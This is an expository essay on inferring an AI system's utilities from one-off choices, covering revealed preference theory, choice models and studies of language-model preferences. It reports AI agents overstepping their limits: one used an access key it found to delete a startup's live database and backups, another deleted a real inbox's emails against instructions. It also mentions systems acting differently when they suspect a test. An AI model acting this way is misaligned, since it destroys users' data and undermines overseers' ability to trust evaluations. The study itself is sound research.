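# Inferring an AI System's Utilities from Choices That Cannot Be Repeated

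## Preferences, utilities and choices that happen once

Utility inference uses an agent's choices to estimate how much it wants each of the outcomes it could bring about. Economists developed it for people buying goods and have since applied it to rats, pigeons and nonhuman primates. AI researchers now apply it to language models. The result is a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices look like picking the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number when chance plays a part. Most methods give one agent many choices, and some repeat the same choice many times. That works for small decisions, but decisions with large and lasting effects tend to come only once, and it is much less clear what an observer can learn from them.

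A case from April 2026 illustrates the problem. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent came across an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. The agent then apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

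The choice alone doesn't show what the agent wanted. It may have cared about finishing the task and given the data no weight. It may have valued the data highly but thought the database was disposable. Or it may have seen a small risk and thought it worth taking. "Want" may also be the wrong word for whatever happened inside the model. The agent's apology doesn't settle the matter, because an observer infers a *revealed preference* from what an agent chooses, not from what it says it wants. Watching the agent face the same choice again would help, but no company is going to put its live database back in front of the same agent.

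### From preferences to numbers

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Economists usually require an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Suppose, simplifying the coding case heavily, that only three outcomes matter: the agent finishes the task and the data survive (Finish), it gives up and the data survive (Stop), or it destroys the data (Loss). Suppose also that it prefers Finish to Stop and Stop to Loss. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Such numbers are called *ordinal utilities* because only their order is meaningful, and any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good set. A cautious agent and a reckless one can have the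 same ranking, so ordinal utilities don't show how much risk of Loss the agent would run to reach Finish, which is the most important question in this case.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get more informative numbers by looking at choices between gambles. Set the utility of Finish at 1 and the utility of Loss at 0. Then offer the agent a choice between Stop for certain and a gamble that yields Finish with probability p and Loss with probability 1 − p. When p is close to 1 the agent should gamble, and when p is close to 0 it should stop. Somewhere in between lies a value at which it is indifferent. Say that value is 0.9. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent only when the two sides are worth the same, so

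u(Stop) = 0.9 × u(Finish) + 0.1 × u(Loss) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The agent will abandon its task rather than accept more than a one-in-ten chance of destroying the data. A more reckless agent might rank the three outcomes in the same order but be indifferent at 0.6, so its utility for Stop would be 0.6.

These are *cardinal utilities*, which means that the relative sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. For the agent with the 0.9, the step from Loss up to Stop is nine times the step from Stop up to Finish. The end points 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 200 and subtract 100, Finish becomes 100, Stop becomes 80 and Loss becomes −100. The steps are now 180 and 20, which is still nine to one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) leaves the implied choices unchanged, but it can change the ratio of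 one utility to another. This is why Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that most economists attach no meaning to the statement that an agent's utility in one situation is twice its utility in another.

Besides completeness and transitivity, the construction requires continuity, which guarantees that the point of indifference exists. An agent that would not accept any chance of Loss, however small, in order to finish has no such point, and no ordinary utility function describes it. The construction also requires independence, which means that if the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion must not reverse the preference.

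The method also needs many questions. A single offer at p = 0.5 shows only whether the utility of Stop lies in the upper or lower half of the scale. Each further offer can halve the remaining range, so seven offers can narrow it to within a hundredth if the agent answers without error and its preferences don't change.

Inferring utilities from choices also requires knowing what the agent believes about the odds. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, while the later theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey derive them from preferences too. An experimenter can state the odds, but nobody stated them to the agent at PocketOS. If it went ahead because it thought the gamble worth taking, its choice fits a reckless agent whose utility for Stop is 0.5 and which put the chance of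 a good outcome at 0.6. The choice fits equally well a very careful agent whose utility for Stop is 0.99 and which put that chance at 0.999. We therefore cannot tell from one observed action whether an agent has bad values or made a bad estimate. This problem arises in practice. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security news site, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, had destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one.

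Inferring preferences from choices goes back to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on what buyers observably do. A buyer who takes one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the one taken. This idea is testable because it requires consistency, meaning that the same buyer must not take the second basket on another occasion when the first is affordable. An observer can check this only by comparing at least two choices, and the comparison is meaningful only if the buyer's ranking has not changed in between. The consistency tests and fitted utilities that researchers now produce for language models also require at least two choices and a ranking that stays the same between them.

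### Why a choice may be unrepeatable

Strictly speaking, no choice happens twice. Thoma argues that decision theory deals with something like a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, when one is not running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate, and so on through everything that affects the choice, rather than a preference for drinking coffee in general. Tomorrow's coffee will differ in some of those respects. Repetition is still useful because most of the differences do not matter to the person drinking. The term *unrepeatable choice* therefore needs a narrower meaning: a decision that nobody can put to the same agent again under conditions that are the same in every respect the agent responds to. A choice might be unrepeatable in this sense for four quite different reasons.

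An *irreversible choice* has an outcome that nobody can undo, such as the deletion of a database. Irreversibility comes in degrees. In the case that Antipov reported, backups restored only part of the data. Irreversibility is also a fact about the world and implies nothing about the chooser. An agent that has wiped one company's records could face the same decision about another company's the next morning, with its dispositions unchanged. Researchers can't repeat the choice because each trial would do lasting harm.

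Making a choice may change the system that makes it. A person who loses everything on a gamble may gamble differently afterwards. An AI agent can change in a similar way through memory, if it keeps notes from one session to the next, or through training, if its developer uses the episode to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). If the system then answers differently the second time, the difference might reflect only this change and nothing about the original preference. Samuelson's consistency requirement does not apply in this case, because it presupposes that the chooser has the same ranking on both occasions.

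Sometimes the system is unchanged but nobody can recreate the situation. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue asked an open-source agent, OpenClaw, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, which was much bigger, the agent began deleting emails, probably because it lost the instruction when it compressed all that mail to fit the model's working memory. This is a single anecdote from a blog, and the explanation is a guess, but it shows how a test can mislead. The test inbox seemed to present the same choice, and the difference in size, which a person setting up the test might reasonably have ignored, seems to have decided the outcome. For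 a decision that depends on the state of a market, or on what several other parties are doing that day, it may be impossible even to list the relevant features.

Finally, the system may recognise the repeat. Suppose an engineer rebuilds a decision down to the last file, and the system works out that this is a reconstruction or a test. It then faces a different choice from the original one, because it no longer believes that the stakes are real. This is called *evaluation awareness*. The system's belief doesn't have to be correct to spoil the repetition, because a system that mistakes a real decision for a test also chooses in the belief that the stakes aren't real.

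Humans usually face all of these obstacles at once. Someone who has decided whether to emigrate has changed the world, has changed as a person, will never see the same circumstances again and would certainly notice being asked a second time. With software, an operator can often save the system and run it again. Restoring a saved copy of the model, along with the text and notes it had in front of it, completely undoes the effects of memory and training. The restored copy cannot remember the earlier run, though it may still pick up clues that something is staged. Restoring the model does not restore the database. Whether the operator can recreate the situation depends on what they recorded. A choice based on a few pages of text is easy to reconstruct, whereas one made halfway through a live negotiation is not. Calling an AI system's decision unrepeatable is therefore not very informative without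 saying which obstacle is in the way. An irreversible decision by a system with no lasting memory, made on a complete written record, is far easier to study than a trivial decision by a system that has since been retrained and whose original weights nobody kept.

### What the numbers describe

How much an observer can infer from a single choice also depends on what a utility function is, and philosophers of economics disagree about that.

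On one view, which Thoma defends, to say that an agent prefers a to b is roughly to say that it chooses a over b, or would if it faced the two. Utilities are a further description of these preferences, and neither implies anything about mental states. Thoma's reason is that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and a theory that doesn't specify the inner causes can cover all of these cases, as well as rats and pigeons, so long as the choices are consistent. This makes the view appealing for AI, where the inner causes are unfamiliar and may resemble nothing in human psychology.

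The standard objection to revealed preference theory is that choices reveal nothing about an agent's preferences unless we also know its beliefs. The model that destroyed a live database it took for a test copy did not reveal a preference for destroying live databases. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that the theorist must describe the options as the agent understands them, a position Thoma calls "limited mentalism", but still treats preference as nothing more than choice. On this view, the model chose to delete *a test database*, and the preference it revealed concerns test databases. This requirement is harder to meet when there is only one decision. With many choices, an observer can vary the information available to the agent and see how its choices change. With only one choice, the observer has to learn from some other source what the agent thought its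 options were, and until then does not know which preference the choice revealed.

The words "or would" also raise a worry. A claim about what an agent would choose is a prediction, and one can ask what in the agent now makes it true. A defender can answer that dispositions need not be mental. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. But a disposition to choose something *on believing it to be available* already sounds much like a preference in the everyday sense. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) argues that the recent defences, including Thoma's, fail.

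The rival view takes a preference to be a mental state that, together with beliefs, causes the choice. Daniel Hausman, whom Thoma treats as its representative, holds that to prefer a to b is to evaluate a as better, taking into account everything the agent finds relevant. Dietrich and List also defend the view that preferences are mental states, by appeal to scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories contain them, although they see only traces in a cloud chamber. Dietrich and List argue that economists should likewise accept that preferences exist, because the best theories of decision-making contain something that plays their role, unless there are independent reasons to doubt those theories. Choices are then evidence about preferences, which are the theory's subject, just as old pots are evidence about the society whose members made them.

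Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen in which a dinner guest, offered a large, a medium and a small apple, takes the medium one. When there is no large apple on offer, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size produces both choices. The natural explanation is that the guest would like a big apple but is too polite to take the biggest one on the table. An observer who saw only the first choice would conclude that the guest likes medium apples best, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

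If utilities summarise dispositions, the deletion at PocketOS is one manifestation of a disposition whose other manifestations nobody will see. A theorist who counted only actual choices would have to say that there is nothing further to discover. On Thoma's version, which admits hypothetical choices, there is a fact about what the agent would have done if the database had been smaller or the backups had been stored elsewhere. The single choice does reveal that the agent preferred that action to the alternatives as it saw them, in exactly that situation. It reveals very little about what the agent wanted in the ordinary sense, such as whether it cared about the company's data. On Thoma's account, we infer such broad attitudes from a pattern of narrow preferences, which one choice cannot supply.

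If utilities are causes, the deletion is one piece of evidence about a hidden state. It may be weak evidence, but other kinds can supplement it. Dietrich and List see no principled reason to restrict the evidence to choices, and would also admit verbal reports and findings from neuroscience. For an AI system, the evidence could include internal activations, which an engineer can record far more completely than anyone can record a brain. Someone who prefers the dispositional view can also use those recordings to estimate how the system would have behaved in cases that never arose.

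All this assumes that the system has an internal state of wanting. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether they have the right kind of internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Interpretationists, who ascribe desires to a system when doing so best makes sense of its behaviour, care mainly about overall patterns in that behaviour and require no particular inner mechanism. A single choice is a problem for them in much the same way as it is for Thoma. Internal measurements can't easily make up for the shortage of behaviour, either. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for locating beliefs or desires in a model's internals are too fragile to use alone and need grounding in what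 the model does. If so, an engineer can infer a preference from the activations behind a single decision only after learning, from decisions the system did repeat, how its preferences are represented.

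## How standard methods use repeated choices

Most methods for inferring utilities use many choices by the same agent, and the repetition serves four purposes. It averages out randomness in the answers. It lets an observer check whether the choices are consistent. It fixes a numerical scale, if the options change from one question to the next. It also cancels the influence of details that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options. For some of these purposes the observer repeats the same question, and for others the observer asks a related question with one thing changed.

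### Averaging out noise

An agent that prefers A to B may still pick B now and then. People slip or lose interest, and a language model normally draws each word of its answer at random from a probability distribution. To infer a preference from such answers, researchers assume that the agent picks the better option more often, and that how much more often depends on how much better it is. The most common version of this assumption is the *logit choice rule*:

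P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

When the two utilities are equal, the agent picks A half the time. A difference of 1 in A's favor raises the probability to 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to 0.95. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of picking A by about 2.7.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 is the logit rule in different notation. It gives each option a positive strength w, equal to e^u, and the probability of picking A over B is w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). In Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, each option's utility varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and the agent picks the option with the higher utility at that moment. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) derives both models by adding a random amount to each option's utility. Drawing that amount from a Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's model, while drawing it from the Gumbel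 distribution, which is lopsided, gives the logit rule. The two models produce similar probabilities, and studies of language models draw on both. For example, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on Thurstone's model and mentions Bradley–Terry as an alternative.

If a model picks A over B seven times out of ten, the logit rule gives an estimated utility difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With only ten answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, so B might have the higher utility. If the model picks A 700 times out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 1.0.

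These utilities are measured in units of the noise in the agent's choices. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-utility option by about 2.7, so an agent with the same values but steadier answers would have larger utility differences. A language model's operator partly controls how steady its answers are through a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always takes its top-scoring word, so the observer learns almost nothing new by asking an identical question again.

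### Checking consistency

Averaging out the noise in repeated choices makes sense only if a stable preference underlies them. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found an exact test for such a preference in a buyer who chooses baskets of goods within a budget. Suppose a buyer has $10 to spend on each of two days.

| | Apples | Pears | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
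| Monday | $1 each | $2 each | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 each | $1 each | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

On Monday the buyer could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining $2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's basket must have the higher utility. On Tuesday the buyer could have bought Monday's basket and had $2 left, so Tuesday's basket must have the higher utility. No utility function satisfies both conditions, although either purchase alone would look sensible.

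This buyer violates the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, which extends Samuelson's consistency requirement from pairs of purchases, like the two in this example, to chains of any length. The axiom rules out any chain in which the buyer chose each basket when the next one cost no more, and chose the last basket when the first was strictly cheaper.

Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will obey the axiom. Afriat's theorem is the surprising converse. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain, the axiom is the *only* consequence of utility maximisation in this setting. Whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies it, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal. To construct one, we look for a utility u and a positive number λ for each purchase,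 where λ is roughly the extra utility of another dollar that day. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at day t's prices).

If the buyer had instead bought 2 apples and 6 pears on Tuesday, also for $10, the two choices would not conflict, because this basket would have cost $14 at Monday's prices, more than the buyer had. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities allow the utility of Tuesday's basket to be anywhere from 2 to 4 higher than that of Monday's. Other values of λ allow other differences. Purchases that pass the test can therefore be consistent with many different utilities.

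The test also depends on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski and his coauthors point out that a constant utility function, which describes a buyer who is indifferent between all baskets, fits any purchases. Without an assumption that excludes this function, no set of choices could fail the test.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such tests to evaluate language models, because the tests don't require known correct answers. A yes-or-no verdict is too crude for this, so Andrews suggests a graded measure, also due to Afriat, which equals 1 for a consistent buyer. The buyer in the table scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the one bought. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, on budgets involving risk, time, food and sharing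 with others. This was better than human subjects did in comparable experiments. But there were not many budgets, and each contained only two goods, so tests with more budgets and more goods might catch more inconsistencies. Another study that Andrews cites found that telling a model to act as, say, a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. Even a perfect score would show only that the model consistently pursues some objective, which could be a terrible one.

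### Recovering a scale from finite data

An observer usually wants to know what the preference is, as well as that one exists. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, analyse when this is possible. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs of options, and Bob must pick one from each pair. Alice's estimate converges on Bob's true preference if three conditions hold. First, there must be tested options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and Alice must eventually offer every pair of tested options. Second, Bob must not be indifferent across whole regions of options. Third, the set of preferences that Alice considers possible must be closed, meaning that no sequence of preferences in the set converges on something outside it.

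Chambers and his coauthors show what goes wrong without the last condition. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob always prefers the larger one. If Alice never asks about 0, then after any finite number of questions, some preference still fits all of Bob's answers but ranks 0 equal to 1, the best option. This preference differs from Bob's only in the small gap between 0 and the lowest number Alice has asked about. An AI researcher may have a similar problem. Thousands of choices between routine outcomes don't limit how an agent might rank an outcome that no question included, unless the researcher assumes something about how the ranking extends to it.

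The same work covers the case where Bob makes mistakes. Alice then looks for the preference under which Bob made the fewest mistakes. Her estimate still converges as long as Bob is more likely to pick the option he prefers than the other one, and she doesn't need to know how likely mistakes are. In this version a computer draws the options at random from a continuous range, so the probability that any question comes up twice is zero. Noise can therefore average out across different questions, but this requires that one fixed preference lies behind all the answers.

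Inferring a utility function takes a further step after inferring a preference. If we divide a utility function by 10, then by 100, then by 1,000, it still implies the same choices, but it approaches a constant function, which implies indifference between all options. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) uses a version of this example to show that estimated utilities can be wrong even when the estimated preference is exactly right. Fixing the end points of the utility scale solves the simple case, but the paper also shows that a unique utility representation, which decision theorists often regard as sufficient, does not guarantee recovery from finite data. Its positive results concern options that pay money, where an option that pays more in every circumstance is clearly better. Few of the outcomes that matter for AI agents have such a clear ordering.

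In practice, researchers fix the scale by varying the options they offer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method varies a probability, but researchers can also vary an amount of money, a delay, or a number of lives.

### The procedure for language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) combined these ideas into a procedure for language models. Much of the later work stems from it.

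The researchers started from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question was a forced choice between two outcomes, labeled A and B. They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with one letter only. They presented each pair in both orders and generally ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, so every comparison yielded a proportion instead of a single answer.

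Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers therefore start with a random selection of pairs and fit provisional utilities to the answers. Comparing outcomes that are obviously far apart would add little, so they next pick pairs whose utilities look close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far. They ask about these, fit the utilities again, and repeat.

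The fit uses Thurstone's model. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ² that best match the observed proportions. With averages one unit apart and both variances equal to 1, for example, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

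Finally, the researchers use the fitted utilities to predict comparisons left out of the fit. The model has 500 averages and 500 variances to adjust, so a good match to the answers used in the fit would be weak evidence of a consistent ranking. Predicting the left-out answers is a harder test because it works only if both sets of choices reflect roughly the same ranking.

Across 23 models, this held-out accuracy rose with general capability. More capable models also had more transitive preferences, and the largest models violated transitivity in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of outcomes, each lottery's utility was closer to the expected utility of its prizes in the more capable models.

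The researchers then varied the options to measure the trade-offs that models make. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay, and changed the sum to find the point of indifference. They also asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, fitted a curve for each country, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This rate appears only as a pattern across many comparisons, and the model's answer to a direct question may contradict it.

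The order of the options can change a model's choice, so it matters to ask in both orders. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. When the sum was $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the format has no option for it. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this markedly improved held-out prediction across a wide range of models. An observer who had asked about the $3,000 only once would have recorded a clear preference for whichever option was listed first.

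Researchers differ in how they handle answers that change with the order of the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which compares models' preferences between countries in different settings, discards these comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 11,581 judgements under a neutral prompt and 9,077 when the setting was Reddit. Discarding removes near-ties that averaging would keep as evidence that two utilities are close.

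Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question inside a long software task. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can be strong even if many individual answers change, so it is better evidence about the overall ranking than about any one choice.

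The outcomes are also hypothetical. A model that picks the kayak does not receive one, so Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting *stated* preferences.

### What later studies found

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Their four groups of outcomes were people of different religions saved, animals saved, people of different countries saved, and political policies. For each model and group, they held back 5% of the pairs and fitted utilities to a selection of the rest, with a median of about 9,100 questions per fit. The utilities predicted the held-back choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889. They ran the models at temperature 0, so the averaging came from using many different pairs and asking in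 both orders.

Some of those predictions were easy, because in three of the groups the outcomes differ in how many people are saved as well as who, and it is easy to predict a choice between saving 1,000 people and saving one. But accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, where no such number helps, so the models' choices do follow a ranking to a considerable extent. It is less clear whether the ranking matters outside the questionnaire, since promising a model its preferred outcomes did not make it write better.

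The procedure was still in use in October 2026, in a form that needs less computation. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a fit to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts, with the order of each pair randomised and the same fixed variance for every concept. The fit takes the probability of each answer from the model's next-token scores.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a good fit is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, leaving out those that could change only in quantity, and wrote three worse and three better versions of each by changing whatever made the outcome desirable. Each outcome and its six variants formed a ladder from worst to best. After checking that another model agreed with the order, they had 100 ladders.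 They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, 10 with each option first. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

On average, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard, or about 63% without the one model trained only to predict text, which scored 10.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on scored 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning scored 25.3%. Models asked to compare two steps directly picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about the ladders. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, so coherence did not simply increase with size, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues' results would suggest. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped at every size.

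A model fails this standard if its win rate dips at any of the seven steps, and with 20 answers per step, one stray answer can cause a dip. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its win rate never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose win rates were flat and showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of cases with reasoning on. For most models the underlying signal was strong, since a smooth rising curve fitted the win rates well and position on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices.

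In Zhou and Ackerman's fits, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility, with a rank correlation of 0.9998. This looks very different from the result of Ajayi and colleagues, who counted reversals one by one. But Zhou and Ackerman varied a number, which is easier to compare than a quality, and they measured the correlation after fitting. Fitting a utility to thousands of answers smooths out individual reversals. Both results can be right if models' choices follow a rough ranking overall but not reliably in particular comparisons. In that case, good average prediction gives limited assurance about any single decision.

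Forced choices also hide the possibility that a model has no preference between two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models first compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then chose between actions in 3,000 scenarios where the values conflicted. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values in each setting, ignoring neutral answers, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

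When models could answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The rankings agreed much better when neutral answers were allowed in these comparisons but not in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because the weak preferences dropped out. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained to produce a stable ranking.

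A neutral answer might reflect indifference, a need for more information, or a trained habit of avoiding controversy, and we can't tell which from these results. But they show that some of the preferences recorded in a forced choice exist only because the model had to pick something. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this. If a model has no preference but always answers "A", a hundred repeats in the same order look like strong evidence of a preference. If it splits evenly, the logit rule treats the two options as equally good, even when the model would have answered that it depends.

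### What one observation cannot do

An observer can do none of the four jobs from a single choice alone. Suppose an agent picks A over B once. Under the logit rule, a larger utility difference in favour of A always fits this choice better, so the best estimate of the difference is infinite. Yet an agent that slightly preferred B would also have picked A almost half the time. The observer also can't cancel the effect of how the options were presented, because there is no second presentation for comparison. But an engineer who knows from earlier questions how erratic a system is, and which position it favours, can allow for both when interpreting a new choice.

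Choosing A over B once gives only the inequality u(A) ≥ u(B). The size of the difference has to come from other choices or from an assumption. A single purchase also can't test consistency, because it never violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, so even an agent that chooses at random will pass.

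## What one choice can establish

Any single choice is consistent with some utility function. Suppose an agent picks an option x. By the definition in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), a utility function u rationalises the pick if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every available option y. The constant utility function that fits any set of purchases also rationalises this pick, because if the agent is indifferent between all the options, u(x) = u(y) for every y.

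Ruling out constant utility functions doesn't help. We can still assign 1 to the option the agent took and 0 to every other option, so that the agent strictly preferred its choice. Economists often require local non-satiation, which means that every basket of goods has a better one close by. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) gives this as an example of a condition that excludes constant functions. But if a buyer spends the whole budget, we can value each basket at what it costs at that day's prices. This meets the requirement, because adding a little more of any good raises a basket's value. It also explains the choice, because no affordable basket costs more than the one the buyer took. The explanation still relies on indifference, since the buyer is indifferent between all the baskets that use up the budget, but local non-satiation allows this.

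A single choice can't be inconsistent, but it can contradict an assumption about what the agent wants. If an agent takes $5 when it could have had $10, perhaps it doesn't prefer more money, or perhaps it misread the offer. Neither explanation makes the agent inconsistent, since nothing else it did conflicts with taking the $5. Similarly, the deletion at PocketOS contradicted what the company hoped its agent wanted, but that doesn't show that it contradicted the agent's own preferences.

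### Picking and choosing

Indifference is common in practice, so it matters beyond the proof. In a Winter 1977 essay in *Social Research*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, which is deciding for reasons, from *picking*, which is taking one of several options while strictly indifferent between them. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a shopper facing a row of identical Campbell's soup cans. The shopper has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one particular can, and could not finish shopping if every such decision required a reason. Someone watching would see the shopper reach for a can whether the shopper was picking or choosing.

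The economist Murray Rothbard argues, in a passage that *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* quotes, that a person who is really indifferent between two alternatives cannot choose between them, so indifference never shows up in action. On that view, every choice reveals a strict preference. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) objects that some decision problems have several equally good solutions, and that the strict-preference view can't account for them.

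Language models give a further reason to side with the objection. A model that has to reply with one letter will produce a letter whether or not it prefers either outcome, as GPT-4o did when it chose whichever of $3,000 and a car was listed first. Rothbard's defenders could reply that the model preferred the first position. It may have, but an observer would still be wrong to infer a preference between the money and the car.

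### How far one choice shifts the odds

To learn more from a choice, an observer needs assumptions about which utilities are plausible and how reliably the agent acts on them. Suppose an agent can either delete some files or ask its user first, and an observer has narrowed its utilities to two candidates. Deleting has a utility 1 higher than asking if the agent is hasty, and 1 lower if it is careful. The observer considers the two candidates equally likely. The observer also assumes that the agent follows the logit choice rule, so a hasty agent deletes with probability 0.731 and a careful one with 0.269.

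The agent deletes the files. By Bayes's rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

(1 / 1) × (0.731 / 0.269) = e¹ ≈ 2.7.

The odds are now about 2.7 to 1 that the agent is hasty, which leaves a 27% chance that it is careful and acted out of character.

If the agent deletes files on ten occasions, each deletion multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the odds reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Even a hasty agent would produce such a run only about 4% of the time. A more typical record would be seven deletions and three questions. Each question cancels one deletion, so the odds would be e⁴, or about 55 to 1. These calculations assume that the occasions are independent. If an odd phrase in the prompt caused all ten deletions, together they would be little more evidence than a single deletion.

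The prior matters much more when there is only one choice. An observer who started with odds of 100 to 1 that the agent was careful would still have odds of about 37 to 1 after one deletion. After ten deletions, the odds would be about 220 to 1 that the agent was hasty.

The calculation also assumes that the difference in utility is 1 in units of noise. If the agent is so steady that the difference is 10, one deletion gives odds of 22,000 to 1, the same odds as ten deletions by the noisier agent. If the difference is 0.1, one deletion gives odds of only 1.1 to 1. With many repeats, the observer could estimate the noise from how often the agent deletes. The observer can't tell from a single deletion whether the agent would delete almost every time or only about half the time, so the strength of the update depends on an assumption about noise that the observer can't check.

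Being unsure about the noise weakens the evidence considerably. If the observer gives equal weight to differences of 10 and 0.1, the odds after one deletion are only about 3.2 to 1. The possibility of a random choice also limits the odds. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent's decision was effectively a coin toss, even a careful agent deletes at least 5% of the time and a hasty one at most 95% of the time, so one deletion can't yield odds above 19 to 1, however strong the preferences are.

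Now suppose the observer wants to know whether the agent was choosing or merely picking. An indifferent agent deletes with probability 0.5. The deletion therefore favours the hasty candidate over indifference by about 1.5 to 1, and by only 2 to 1 even if a hasty agent would always delete. But before the choice, the observer thought that an agent with a preference was as likely to be careful as hasty, so the probability of deletion was 0.5 whether or not the agent had a preference. The choice is therefore no evidence about whether a preference existed. The same is true when a shopper takes one of a hundred soup cans, if the observer had no prior idea which can the shopper might favour.

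### What the agent turned down

People often infer what others like from one choice. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether this reasoning roughly follows the calculation above. Their model adds up the utilities of an option's contents, applies the logit rule, and uses Bayes's rule to infer the chooser's preferences from the choice.

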